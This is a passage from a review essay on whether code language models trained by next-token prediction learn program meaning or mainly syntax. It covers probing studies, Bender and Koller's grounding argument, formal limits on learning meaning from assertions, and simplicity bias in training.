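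*A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* (Anand, Verma and colleagues, 2024) examined which relations in Python programs attention heads miss, using models with between 110 million and 3.7 billion parameters. Earlier researchers had counted an attention weight only if it was above 0.3, which discards more than 99.5% of the weights. The heads that looked best under that rule often just attended to the next token. The 2024 study used a threshold of 0.05, which gave the best balance between finding true relations and avoiding false ones. Even then, the heads captured only 30 to 40% of the syntactic relations and around half of the data-flow relations.

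Most of the missing relations were between syntactic tokens, such as keywords and operators, and the names that programmers choose. In `if ignore is None`, for instance, a CodeBERT head connected `if` to `is` but not to `ignore`. The equivalent in `count_above` would be connecting `if` to `>` but not to `x` or `t`. Anand and colleagues argue that such a model can't work out which path a program will take, because the path depends on the values of the names in the condition. They suggest this could be a fundamental limitation of the transformer, the architecture all these models share.

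The evidence from Anand and colleagues is too weak to conclude that the models can't use a syntax tree. It better supports the narrower claim that no single attention head contains a complete one. They took the best single head in each layer, so they would miss a relation that several heads capture together. That could also explain why their largest models seemed to capture the least, since larger models usually have more heads over which a relation can be spread. Wu and colleagues also trained a small transformer to trace variables, which shows that the architecture can follow values through a program.

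### What a probe can establish

These disagreements come partly from the probing method. A program's text fully determines properties such as whether one variable gets its value from another. If a model's activations preserve the text, they contain everything needed to work out these properties, and a powerful enough probe could learn to do so even if the model never does, as Jin and Rinard's strongest probe did with the false robot states.

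Researchers usually use simple probes, which detect only easily extracted information, so a low score may just mean that the model stores the information in a more complicated form. When Troshin and Chirkova replaced their linear probes with small neural networks, most results hardly changed, but the probes for data flow performed significantly better. Anand and colleagues found a similar problem using a method that sorts activations into clusters without training a classifier. Each property usually needed about twice as many clusters as it had possible values, which suggests that a linear probe could not separate the values properly.

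A researcher can also miss a property by probing the wrong layer. Ma and colleagues found that, in the smaller models, shallow layers were best for telling whether tokens belonged to the same subtree, and deeper layers were best for telling what role each token had. The direction in which a model reads also matters. CodeGPT2, the only model in Troshin and Chirkova's comparison trained purely by next-token prediction, did worse than the others at spotting a wrongly used variable. At each token, it had seen only the code to the left, which may not be enough to show that the variable is wrong. Ma and colleagues conclude that their probes can only show that a property is more or less observable, and that a poor score does not show that it is absent.

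A good score also does not show that the model uses the information. CodeRL, a version of CodeT5 trained further with rewards based on test results, writes better programs than CodeT5, but Anand and colleagues found that its attention did not capture code relations any better. Troshin and Chirkova found that fine-tuning a model to detect defects or duplicate code made syntax and data flow harder to recover, even though this information seems relevant to those tasks. They suspect that the fine-tuned models had come to rely on spurious features.

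To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change or remove it inside the model and check whether the output changes. Wu and colleagues did this for their small model, but researchers have done it much less for ordinary code models.

### Variable types across programming languages

*Beyond Syntax* (North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo, 2025) studied how three general language models trained by next-token prediction, LLaMA 2 7B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 2.8B, keep track of variable types, such as whether `x` is an integer. Python, Java and Go declare types differently, so a model could have a separate mechanism for each language or one shared by all three.

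North and colleagues found shared attention heads in every model. In all the generated test programs across all three languages, these heads put their highest weight for a variable's name on the token that gives its type. The researchers then trained probes to read the type from the activations at the variable's name. Probes trained on one language mostly worked on the others. In LLaMA 2, a probe trained only on Python was 100% accurate on Java and Go. The weakest transfer was in Pythia, where a probe trained on Go was 72% accurate on Java.

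North and colleagues then switched off the shared heads by setting their output to zero. Every probe had previously been 100% accurate on the language it was trained on. With the heads off, the Python probes fell to between 30% and 55%, so the heads had supplied much of the type information those probes could read. The Java probes still scored between 85% and 98%, and the Go probes ranged from 40% to 91%. North and colleagues suggest that the Java and Go probes could use clues from each language's own syntax. They conclude that early layers handle the syntax of particular languages and pass information to shared components in the middle layers.

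This is good evidence against the idea that next-token prediction teaches only the surface forms of each language, since the models represent a type in much the same way whether it comes from Python or Java code. But a type is a modest piece of meaning, because the programs state it in their text. It does not determine which value a function returns. For example, `count_above` has the same types with either comparison. The experiment also measured how switching off the heads affected the probes, not the code that the models write, so it is unclear how much the models rely on these heads when they predict the next token.

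### Predictions that change when names change

Researchers can avoid the problems of probing by looking only at a model's answers. If two programs behave identically, a model that captures their meaning should give the same answers to questions about their behaviour. Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models*, changed Java methods in six ways that preserved their meaning. They renamed variables, swapped independent statements, inserted an unused string, converted between `for` and `while` loops, replaced `switch` statements with `if` statements, and flipped the values of true-or-false variables while adjusting the rest of the method to match.

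Researchers asked code models to predict a method's name from its body. In one example, a model correctly predicted `compareTo` for a method that compares two objects. After they renamed the method's parameter from `other` to `var0`, the model predicted `getCount`, although the code still did the same thing. Across the study, even small edits often changed the models' answers. Models that used data and control dependencies were less sensitive to these edits than models that used only the syntax tree, and larger training sets usually helped.

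Paul and colleagues cite the study by Rabin and colleagues as evidence that the internal representations of code language models are sensitive to such edits. But the study tested code2vec, code2seq and a graph neural network, which are specialised models rather than language models pre-trained to predict text. It also compared the models' predictions, not their representations. Its measure counts any change in the answer, including a switch from one wrong name to another, so it reflects inconsistency more than loss of accuracy.

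Predicting a method's name is also a poor test of whether a model follows the code's behaviour. Java programmers often call the parameter of `compareTo` `other`, so the parameter's name is a legitimate clue to the method's name. A model that ignored it would probably do worse on real code. The drop in output prediction that Le and colleagues found is more relevant, because they tested language models on a question about behaviour.

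The same passage in Paul and colleagues cites Ma and colleagues for the claim that next-token training misses higher-level constructs. This evidence is also weak. Ma and colleagues' probes did recover syntax more easily than semantics. But they also took CodeBERT's scores as a sign that filling in hidden tokens helps a model learn semantics, and most of their smaller models were not trained by next-token prediction alone.

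The passage cites the 2023 paper by Fried and colleagues on InCoder, a model that can fill in gaps in code as well as continue it, for the claim that models miss common usage patterns. It cites a 2022 paper by Shi and colleagues on using code graphs in code search for the claim that specialised architectures capture these patterns efficiently. Neither gap-filling nor code search directly tests usage patterns. A model that finds the right function for a description may be matching the names in it, and a model that fills a gap well may only be repeating a frequent sequence of calls. To support the claim about architectures, a study would have to compare models trained on the same code with and without the specialised structure, and test whether they choose the right calls in unfamiliar programs.

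## The view that program text alone does not carry meaning

Code models may learn meaning less well than syntax because program text shows its syntax but not what happens when the program runs. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, make the best-known argument of this kind, first about natural language and then about code. They hold that a model trained only on form has "a priori no way to learn meaning". Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, which in conversation is what the speaker intends to communicate.

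The main illustration in "Climbing towards NLU" is a thought experiment about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable, which the octopus taps. It has never seen the islands, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns and learns to predict how one person will reply to the other. When it cuts the cable and takes that person's place, it can keep up small talk. But it can't give useful advice on building a coconut catapult, because it has nothing to connect the word "coconut" to.

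For the code version, Bender and Koller imagine a language model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub. The model can have any design and be trained for any length of time, but its training data is only the code, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs. It is then asked to run a program and give the output. Bender and Koller take the meaning of a Java program to be the function from its inputs to its outputs. This is a looser definition than a collection of traces, but the training text still leaves it out. They concede that the test is ridiculous and unfair, but argue that it is unfair because anyone who knows what Java code means can run it, and the code by itself doesn't show how. They add that more code would make no difference.

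The argument is strong when the text would be the same whatever the programs meant. Jin and Rinard trained their model on random robot programs together with starting and final grids. Without the grids, no learner could tell from the programs which way the robot turns. One of the false meanings they used to check their probes swaps left and right turns, and a random list of instructions looks the same under either meaning. Programmers, however, choose what to write because of what it does, so their code may contain some evidence of its meaning.

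The argument is hard to test by experiment. Bender and Koller reported that GPT-2, an early next-token model, could not complete "Three plus five equals", and suggested that no pure language model could. The larger GPT-3 soon got such questions right, as Julian Michael (2020) recounts in *To Dissect an Octopus*. Michael points out that this doesn't refute Bender and Koller, who claim only that some sufficiently sensitive test will eventually expose a learner trained on form. Failures also prove little, because a model trained to produce plausible continuations of web text has no particular reason to produce correct ones. A wrong answer may just mean that the prompt didn't draw out what the model had learned.

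### Assertions as evidence of meaning

The Java on GitHub does contain some inputs and outputs, because programmers publish unit tests, short programs that check whether other code gives the right results. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) gives the example `x = 3; assert x == 3`. In Python, `assert` stops the program with an error if its condition is false, and programmers mostly write assertions that pass. A model trained on many such lines could learn what assignment does. The line `assert count_above([3, 5, 5], 5) == 0` is likewise evidence that `>` excludes equal values.

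Bender and Koller anticipated this reply. They accept that a system could learn the meaning of Java from unit tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. Such a system would have some grounding, a link to something beyond the text.

Merrill and colleagues asked whether assertions would be enough for a perfect learner with unlimited data. They replace the tests in a corpus with an assertion oracle, an imaginary device that answers one kind of question: do two expressions have the same value in a given context? The context, written $\kappa$, is the text before and after the expression. If $[\![e \mid \kappa]\!]_L$ is the value of expression $e$ in context $\kappa$ in language $L$, the oracle is

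$$\aleph_L(e, e' \mid \kappa) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } [\![e \mid \kappa]\!]_L = [\![e' \mid \kappa]\!]_L \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The oracle gives a learner much more information than a corpus does, because the learner can query it about any two expressions in any context and always gets a correct answer. If a learner can't work out a language from the oracle, it can't do so from the assertions in real code either.

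Merrill and colleagues then define what it would take to emulate the language's meaning. An emulator, $\mu$, questions the oracle and turns each expression into a representation, much as a language model turns text into activations. A second procedure, $\delta$, receives the representations of two expressions and a context, and has to decide whether the expressions have the same value there. It can't consult the oracle, so it depends on what the emulator stored. Emulation succeeds if

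$$[\![e \mid \kappa]\!]_L = [\![e' \mid \kappa]\!]_L \iff \delta(\mu_L(e), \mu_L(e') \mid \kappa)$$

for every pair of expressions, in every context where both are valid. The same $\mu$ and $\delta$ must also work for every language in a given class, because the learner doesn't know in advance which language it faces. They don't have to know what the values are, only which expressions share one.

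Merrill and colleagues prove that emulation is possible if each expression has the same value wherever it appears, a property they call strong transparency. Sums of whole numbers are an example, since `2+6` is 8 both on its own and inside `2+6+4`. The emulator goes through all possible strings, shortest first, and queries the oracle to check whether each one equals the expression. It then stores the first match's position in the list.

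| Expression | First match |
|---|---|
| `2+6` | `8` |
| `4+4` | `8` |
| `3+4` | `7` |

To compare two expressions, $\delta$ only checks whether their stored positions are the same. The search always ends, because it eventually reaches the expression itself. A match found for the expression on its own holds in every context, because context can't change its value. The method is extremely slow, since ten digits and a plus sign make $11^k$ strings of length $k$, but the proof only has to show that emulation is possible.

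Ordinary Python isn't strongly transparent. The value of `x + 6` depends on what the program assigned to `x`, and `n` in `count_above` can change every time the loop runs. To show what can go wrong, Merrill and colleagues construct a class of languages made up of programs like this one:

```python
def leq():
    return 500 < M
print(leq())
```

Each language also contains the same programs with `print(True)` as the last line. The number 500 is replaced by other numbers in other programs, but `M` has one fixed value throughout a language. `M` can be any whole number or infinity, and no program defines it. The learner has to determine when `leq()` has the same value as `True`.

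Suppose `M` is infinite. Then the oracle answers yes every time the emulator asks whether `leq()` equals `True`. The emulator must stop eventually, so say the largest number it asked about was 500. If `M` were 501, the oracle would have given the same answers, and the emulator would have stored the same representations. But in the program that contains `501 < M`, `leq()` is true if `M` is infinite and false if `M` is 501. Since $\delta$ receives the same information in both cases, it gives the same answer, which must be wrong in one of them. This happens wherever the emulator stops, so no emulator works for the whole class.

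### How far the theorems reach

Merrill and colleagues blame the failure on constructs like variable binding, which assigns values to names. But their example also depends on a value that no program defines and that has infinitely many possibilities. If every program began with `M = 501`, anyone who knew Python could evaluate them. They also note that emulation is always possible for a single known language whose values a computer can work out. So the second theorem shows that emulation can fail without strong transparency, but it doesn't show that emulation fails for every language with variables.

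The failure also depends on numbers having no maximum. In a footnote, Merrill and colleagues observe that if there is a maximum, the learner can find `M` by repeatedly halving the range. For numbers up to a million, this takes about 20 questions. Even the emulator that stopped at 500 could answer correctly for every program with a number up to 500. Their definition allows no errors, and they list a probabilistic version as an open question. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a model that predicts the right output for nearly all the programs people write.

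The blog post *Ungrounded Meaning* (2021) raises further objections to an earlier version of the proof, which relied on the fact that no general method can decide whether a program will ever stop. It compares the theorem to worst-case estimates of an algorithm's running time, which can be far from the actual running time. It also objects that people couldn't pass the test either, and that a richer language could include a statement that a program never stops. These objections apply to the published proof too. A human tester couldn't tell from a finite number of runs whether `M` was infinite or only larger than every number tested, but could if a comment gave its value.

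Real corpora contain many such comments, along with documentation, tutorials that show a call next to its result, and logs of program runs. The oracle represents these only through the equalities they imply, so a corpus can be richer in this respect than the theorem allows for. Bender and Koller could reply that a comment is only more form, and that a model has to understand English to use it. This objection is stronger against prose than against logged results, which a model can match directly with the code that produced them.

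In other respects, a corpus is worse than the oracle. Merrill and colleagues consider text from many authors with different beliefs. They prove that if the oracle answers yes whenever two expressions are equal for at least one author, even unlimited assertions may not determine which expressions have the same meaning. In code, a function called `size` might count items in one project and bytes in another, though this is less confusing when the rest of the file shows which `size` is in use.

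### Models trained on equations

The theorems describe ideal learners, so Wu, Merrill and colleagues tested whether ordinary language models could learn meaning in the same way (*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, 2022). They trained a next-token model with 86.8 million parameters on equations between logical formulas, such as `(T ∧ F) = (F ∨ F)`, where `T` and `F` stand for true and false and the two sides always have the same value. The training text never stated that value, because neither `T` nor `F` could stand alone on one side of an equation. They then froze the model and trained a probe to judge whether two new formulas were equal, a task on which guessing would score 50%.

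| Training text | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Equations `a=b` only | 50.5% |
| Also the reverse, `b=a` | 50.3% |
| Also `a=a` and `b=b` | 92.7% |
| All of these | 98.8% |

The same probe scored about 50% on an untrained model, so the probe wasn't doing the logic itself. In a separate test without a probe, the trained model gave the correct truth value a higher probability in a slot next to a formula 97.0% of the time. The model was a standard transformer, and nobody built in the meaning of `=`, so this is good evidence against the claim that a learner must be built to interpret such statements.

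But the model learned nothing measurable from the plain equations. It needed lines equating each formula with itself, and programmers have little reason to write `assert 8 == 8`. Wu, Merrill and colleagues did not test whether a small share of such lines, say 1%, would be enough. Code also offers evidence that their artificial language lacked, such as assertions that compare an expression with a plain number.

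They then made the meaning depend on context, without changing the syntax. In the new version, `(¬T)` reverses the meaning of `T` in the neighbouring part of the formula. Probe accuracy fell from 98.8% to 79.9%. In the direct test, the next-token model averaged 91.1%, with much more variation between versions of the test. A masked-token model trained on the same data fell from 95.4% to 50.4%, no better than guessing. Context dependence made meaning harder to learn, consistent with the theory, but the next-token model still learned much of it.

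Text can carry evidence of meaning without any explicit equations. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, prove that a model that has perfectly learned the probabilities of its training text contains enough information to tell whether one sentence implies another. The proof assumes that writers follow basic principles of communication, such as avoiding redundancy. After writing that all the dogs barked, a writer has little reason to add that some of them did, so the rarity of that pairing is a clue that the first sentence implies the second. Similarly, few programmers would put `if x > 3:` directly inside `if x > 5:`.

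This result is about what an ideal model could learn from ideal writers. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024) notes that the result doesn't show that next-word prediction can teach meaning in full unless meaning consists entirely of judging implications. The meaning of code involves more than that, since a model could know that `x > 5` implies `x > 3` but lose track of `n` in a loop. The result still weakens the claim that text without outputs contains no information about meaning.

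### The dispute over the Karel result

Jin and Rinard present their robot experiment as evidence against Bender and Koller's view. Their model learned some program meaning by next-token prediction alone, but each program in its training text followed five pairs of starting and final grids.

Bender and Koller's argument is compatible with this result. Their Java scenario excludes sample inputs and outputs, and they accept that a model could learn meaning from text that comes with grounding data. On this reading, the grids are the grounding data, and the experiment confirms that a model can learn from them.

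Jin and Rinard reply to the claim that a developer must equip the learner to interpret tests. Their model was a standard transformer whose design didn't mark the grids as inputs and outputs or link them to the instructions that followed. It learned the connection by predicting tokens. Jin and Rinard also note that the impossibility theorem makes strong assumptions that their setting doesn't satisfy. Their language has no variables, and an operation always has the same effect on a given grid, so it is closer to the case in which emulation works.

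Jin and Rinard are right about the learner, but their experiment does not test the original Java scenario. Whether it shows that a model can learn meaning from "text alone" depends on whether a grid written out as tokens counts as text or as grounding. If it counts as text, text alone can teach some meaning. If it counts as grounding, so do the unit tests and logged results on the web, and the Java scenario doesn't describe the data that developers use. Either way, the practical question for code models is how much of this evidence their training text contains and how well they learn from it, which none of these studies measures.

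The distinction between text and grounding also matters less for programs than for language about physical things such as coconuts. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) argues that text contains the relations among concepts but not their content, which comes from the senses. If so, a text-only model's grasp of the colour red would be incomplete, but it is hard to see what the model would miss about the number 2 in `count_above`, where only its relation to other numbers matters. Bender and Koller themselves allow that language can be about abstract worlds such as bank accounts and computer file systems. Inputs and outputs from those worlds can appear in text without losing anything a program depends on.

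### Limits that allow for approximation

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, avoid one weakness of the earlier theorem by not requiring perfect answers. They ask how often any system could recover what a speaker meant from the words alone, even after unlimited training. Let $M$ be the intended meaning, $U$ the utterance and $C$ the context, which includes everything the speaker and listener share apart from the utterance. The uncertainty that remains after reading the words has two parts:

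$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U)$$

The first part is the uncertainty that would remain even for a listener who knew the context, and the second is what only the context can resolve. If there are $|\mathcal{M}|$ possible meanings, the probability $p$ of choosing the right one satisfies

$$p \le 1 - \frac{H(M \mid U) - H_2(p)}{\log(|\mathcal{M}| - 1)}$$

where $H_2(p)$ is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability $p$. The more a message depends on context, the lower the ceiling.

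Cheng and Cotterell tested this on about 905,000 Mandarin subtitles, a fifth of which left out a pronoun that viewers could infer from the scene. The theory implied a maximum score of about 93% for identifying the pronoun. Copying the pronoun when it was there and otherwise guessing "I" scored 85%, and classifiers trained on the activations of six language and vision-language models did little better. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and Cheng and Cotterell expect that larger ones might get closer to 93%.

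Their theory concerns human language, and how it applies to code depends on which kind of meaning we consider. The text of a self-contained program, together with the rules of its language, determines what the program does on every input, so $H(M \mid U)$ is zero and the formula sets no limit. Some uncertainty remains when a program reads a setting from a missing file or calls a library whose version isn't given, as with the undefined `M`. The programmer's intention can also be uncertain. If someone writes `count_above` with `>=` and no comment, the code determines that `[3, 5, 5]` with a threshold of 5 gives 2, but not whether the programmer meant to count the fives.

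## The view that the training loss favours surface patterns

Next-token training adjusts a model only in ways that lower its loss. A model can lower its loss a lot by learning which tokens usually appear together, and perhaps only slightly more by working out what the code does. Training text contains some evidence of what programs do, in assertions, documentation and logged results. On this view, a model can therefore learn meaning from text, but it learns surface patterns first and may never learn much beyond them.

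This view has different practical consequences from Bender and Koller's. If the text contains no evidence of meaning, as they argue, a larger model or a longer training run won't help. If the evidence is there but barely affects the loss, both should help eventually, as should changes to the data or the training task that increase its effect.

### What one operator is worth

The function `count_above` gives an idea of the imbalance. Of its 26 visible tokens, 14 are keywords, punctuation or operators: `def`, `for`, `in`, `if` and `return`, two parentheses, a comma, three colons, and `=`, `>` and `+=`. The other 12 are names and numbers. Suppose that early in training a model gives each of the 13 syntax tokens other than `>` a probability of 0.1, and that later it gives each of them 0.99. These probabilities are illustrative, not measured. In nats, the unit that natural logarithms produce (one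 nat is about 1.44 bits), the total loss on the function falls by

$$13 \times \ln\frac{0.99}{0.1} \approx 29.8$$

Now suppose the model gives `>` and `>=` a probability of one half each. Becoming certain of the right one saves

$$\ln\frac{1}{0.5} \approx 0.69$$

The operator decides whether the function returns 0 or 2 for `[3, 5, 5]` and a threshold of 5, but predicting it correctly reduces the loss only about a forty-third as much as predicting the other 13 tokens correctly.

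The exact ratio depends on the starting probabilities, and the 13 tokens are not purely a matter of syntax. Python's grammar leaves few options after `def count_above(xs, t)`, so the colon there is easy to predict. But after the line that opens the loop, the grammar allows almost any statement, and predicting `if` requires some idea of what the function is for. *Adaptive Critical Token-Aware Retrieval for Repository-Level Code Generation* (2026) found that four code models made mistakes and were unsure most often at names and keywords, and that they got keywords wrong more often than expected. Part of the 29.8 nats therefore comes from tokens that depend on what the programmer wants the code to do.

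A model may avoid the 0.69-nat loss on the operator without following the program, because it can associate the word "above" with `>`. Running the code helps prediction mainly where the text states a result, as in `assert count_above([3, 5, 5], 5) == 0`. The answer must be 0, 1, 2 or 3, so a model that guesses evenly would have a loss of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ nats on it. That is twice the loss on the operator, but it comes from one of the line's 15 tokens, and most functions have no such line nearby.

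### How much of code is syntax

The proportion of syntax tokens in `count_above` is typical of Python. Rahman, Palani and Rigby (2019), in *Natural Software Revisited*, asked how much of the predictability of code comes from such tokens. Rahman's master's thesis (2018), *Analyzing the Predictability of Source Code*, contains an earlier version of the study with detailed figures. The researchers collected between 23 and 26 million tokens in each of seven programming languages from 134 open-source projects. They then trained n-gram models, which predict each token from the few before it using counts of how often sequences occur, once on all the tokens and once without separators (such as brackets and semicolons), keywords and operators. The last column below shows how much removing these tokens increased the average loss per token for models that used sequences of three tokens.

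| Language | Separators | Keywords | Operators | All syntax tokens | Increase in loss without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 44.0% | 9.4% | 5.9% | 59.2% | 90% |
| Python | 42.0% | 5.0% | 6.4% | 53.4% | 82% |
| JavaScript | 47.2% | 6.9% | 6.5% | 60.6% | 35% |
| Scala | 39.3% | 7.4% | 7.3% | 54.0% | 13% |
| Ruby | 23.4% | 8.4% | 8.9% | 40.7% | 43% |

Syntax tokens make up more than half of the code in most of these languages, and removing them makes the rest harder to predict, by amounts that vary widely between languages. In Java, the increase reached 101% with sequences of ten tokens. As a rough estimate, if the remaining 41% of tokens have twice the average loss, they account for about 82% of the total loss, and the syntax tokens, at 59% of the text, account for 18%. Names are probably easier to predict when the surrounding brackets are visible, so the true share for syntax may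 be somewhat higher. Still, a model that has learned the short sequences in Java has already achieved most of the possible reduction in loss on syntax, and most of its remaining loss is on names and literals.

Removing syntax tokens also brought code closer to English in predictability. With all tokens included, a collection of English books needed about 2.9 times as many bits per word as Java needed per token. After syntax tokens were removed from the code and common function words from the English, the ratio fell to about 1.5, and for English posts on Stack Overflow it was about 1.2. Rahman and colleagues concluded that code without syntax is only slightly more predictable than English. In earlier work summarised by Casalnuovo and colleagues, however, the gap grew after a similar removal. Differences in the texts and in the lists of removed words may explain the conflict. Both found that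 code without its syntax tokens is still more predictable than English, so grammar can't be the only reason for the gap.

Library calls are one source of the remaining regularity. When Rahman kept only names from Java's standard library, the text was more predictable than Java code with only its syntax tokens removed, which needed 20 to 30% more bits. Programmers open and close files in much the same way in banking and hospital programs, but a class called `BankAccount` appears only in the banking program.

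Language models use different tokens from these n-gram models, so the shares in the table would differ for them. For example, a tokenizer can split a long name into several pieces, which would give names more weight in the loss. In *Compressed Code* (2026), Siniaev, Chelombitko and Komissarov found that symbols used mainly for programming and formatting make up between 5.1% and 14.6% of the vocabularies of three current tokenizers. These percentages don't measure how often the symbols occur in code, because a vocabulary counts each symbol only once.

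### Simple statistics first

A large reduction in loss from common patterns would explain why a model learns them, but not necessarily why it learns them first. Simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to fit simple regularities in their training data before complicated ones, might explain the order. In text, the simplest regularity is how often each token occurs, followed by how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs, and so on.

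Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested this on checkpoints of the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They generated artificial text from counts of the tokens and token pairs in the training corpus. One kind of text matched the frequency of each token but was otherwise random, and another also matched the frequency of each pair. They did the same for sequences of three and four tokens. A model that relies only on token frequencies should predict the first kind well. Once its predictions depend on grammar, it should predict that text less well, because the text has no grammar.

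The loss on the two simplest kinds of artificial text, based on single-token and token-pair frequencies, fell steeply, reached a low point between about 64 and 256 training steps, and rose until about step 1,000. The low point came earlier for single tokens than for pairs. Later in training the loss fell again, apparently because the models had learned to identify the kind of text from the text itself. The loss did not fall and then rise in this way for sequences of three or four tokens, though the loss on three-token text levelled off at about the same stage.

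Belrose and colleagues also give a reason to expect this order. Write $x$ for a text encoded as numbers and $\mu$ for the average text. If the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is smooth enough, its average over all texts is a sum of terms:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(x)] = \sum_{\alpha} \frac{(\partial^{\alpha}\mathcal{L})(\mu)}{\alpha!}\,\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^{\alpha}]$$

Each $\alpha$ picks out a group of positions in the text. The last factor is a statistic of the data involving those positions, and the fraction measures how sensitive the model's loss is to it. For text, Belrose and colleagues prove that these statistics are equivalent to the frequencies of token sequences, including sequences with gaps. They argue that in an untrained model the terms for large groups should be small, so training first fits the statistics of single tokens, then those of pairs. They present this argument as an intuition that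 motivates their experiments, not as a proof.

The early stages are easy to see in what models write. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen trained five English models with 124 million parameters each. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens in their output were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of their completions contained the phrase "of the first". By step 10,000, they mostly wrote coherent sentences.

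The order does not seem to be specific to transformers. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared 1,418 checkpoints of transformers and two other kinds of network. In all three, the probabilities assigned to English words first came to resemble single-word frequencies, then the predictions of two-, three-, four- and five-word n-gram models in turn. Larger models later moved further from the simplest statistics. Since three different designs went through the same stages, the cause probably lies in the data or the training task.

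N-gram models use only neighbouring tokens, but Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) studied interactions between tokens anywhere in a text in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*. In a three-token interaction, two tokens jointly affect which third token is likely, in a way that neither does alone. The researchers built simplified transformers in which $n$ layers can represent interactions among at most $2^{n-1}+1$ tokens, so models with two, four and six layers are limited to 3, 9 and 33 tokens. They trained these models on TinyStories, a collection of simple English stories, and used each one to rewrite 620 test passages a token at a time. This produced three "clones" of the text, each retaining interactions only up to a known size.

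Rende and colleagues then trained an ordinary masked-token model on the original stories and tested it on the clones during training. Its loss on the 3-token clone hardly changed after 10,000 steps, and on the 9-token clone it levelled off after 30,000. On the 33-token clone it was still falling when training ended at 100,000 steps. A small model trained by next-token prediction followed the same order, and its loss on the simpler clones levelled off within 500 steps. They warn that the rewritten passages might keep traces of the originals, which could make the limits on interaction size less exact.

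If code models learn in this order, they should learn to predict results late. The 0 in the assertion about `count_above` depends jointly on the threshold, the operator, the numbers in the list and the loop that connects them. But some syntax depends on distant tokens too. To close the right number of brackets, a model has to keep track of all the open ones, and in Python the indentation of a line can depend on a statement many lines above. A model that had learned only which pairs of tokens occur together would write plausible fragments but often invalid programs. So this research more directly supports the claim that models learn surface patterns early than the claim that they learn syntax early. Belrose's and Rende's teams both worked with mostly English text, and nobody appears to have repeated their experiments on code alone.

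### Names as shortcuts

Names let a model predict what code does without working it out, as in this example:

```python
max_value = values[0]
for v in values:
    if v > max_value:
        max_value = v
assert max_value == max(values)
```

A model can predict the call to `max` in the last line from the name `max_value`. If the variable were called `r`, the model would have to follow the loop to see that `r` ends up holding the largest value. If the programmer had typed `<` by mistake, the loop would find the smallest value, but the model could still predict `max` from the name.

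Such names also reduce what a model could gain by following the loop. Suppose that it only has to choose between `max` and `min`. Without any clue, an even guess costs 0.69 nats. If the name is right 95% of the time and the model gives it exactly that much weight, the average cost is

$$-0.95\ln 0.95 - 0.05\ln 0.05 \approx 0.20$$

so tracking the values perfectly can save at most 0.20 nats more. The better programmers are at naming things, the less a model gains from checking the names against the code. These probabilities are also illustrative, but the effect holds for any reliable clue. About three quarters of the remaining 0.20 nats comes from the 5% of cases in which the name misleads, so code with bad names or bugs may be especially useful for teaching a model to track values.

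Experiments that change the names in code fit this explanation but do not establish that the training loss is the cause. For example, Le and colleagues found that changing names made models worse at predicting output. This shows that trained models use names, but not how they came to use them. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) suggests that models rely on names because names were highly predictive during training, but notes that its experiments do not identify where the influence arises.

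In one of those experiments, the researchers shuffled varying proportions of the tokens in code, which destroys the program but keeps its vocabulary, and then had GPT-3.5-turbo summarise it. The summaries still scored between about 15 and 18 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. The vocabulary alone is evidently enough for part of the score. But a summary can overlap with the reference just by naming the right topic, so these scores are weak evidence of whether the model could follow the code when a task required it.

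### Common patterns or simple ones

Models might learn simple patterns first only because those patterns are usually also more common in the training data. Biderman and colleagues suggest that the real bias may be towards frequent patterns, and that the world, or the way people collect data, happens to make simple patterns frequent. Chang and colleagues found that their models learned frequent words earlier than rare ones, and Scivetti and colleagues found that Pythia learned the meaning of "let alone" before that of rarer expressions. Both findings fit a bias towards either simple or frequent patterns.

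The two explanations lead to different remedies. If the cause is frequency, developers could teach program meaning earlier by adding more text that shows the results of running code. If models learn simple patterns more readily even when complicated ones are equally common, extra examples would help less, and developers would also have to remove the clues that let models use shortcuts.

In the variable-tracing experiment by Wu and colleagues, the model learned its shortcut before it learned to trace variables, even though tracing works for more programs. How often a rule applies therefore can't be the only thing that determines when a model learns it, and the result is some evidence that simplicity also matters. But the model was small and the programs were artificial.

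A better test would vary the frequency and complexity of patterns separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that researchers rarely control training data this way at realistic scale because of the cost. Biderman and colleagues cite a smaller 2024 experiment in which the mix of simple and complex sentences in the training data determined whether models learned hierarchical grammar rules or surface shortcuts.

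Simple patterns are not always patterns of form. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial language. For example, an input containing `DARK_RED` and `SMALL_CIRCLE` always had the answer `RED_CIRCLE`. Nothing in the answers indicated that `RED_CIRCLE` had more in common with `RED_SQUARE` than with `BLUE_STAR`. Even so, early in training the models represented inputs with a shared colour or shape as similar. With enough capacity and time, this structure faded, and the representations came to depend mainly on the answer.

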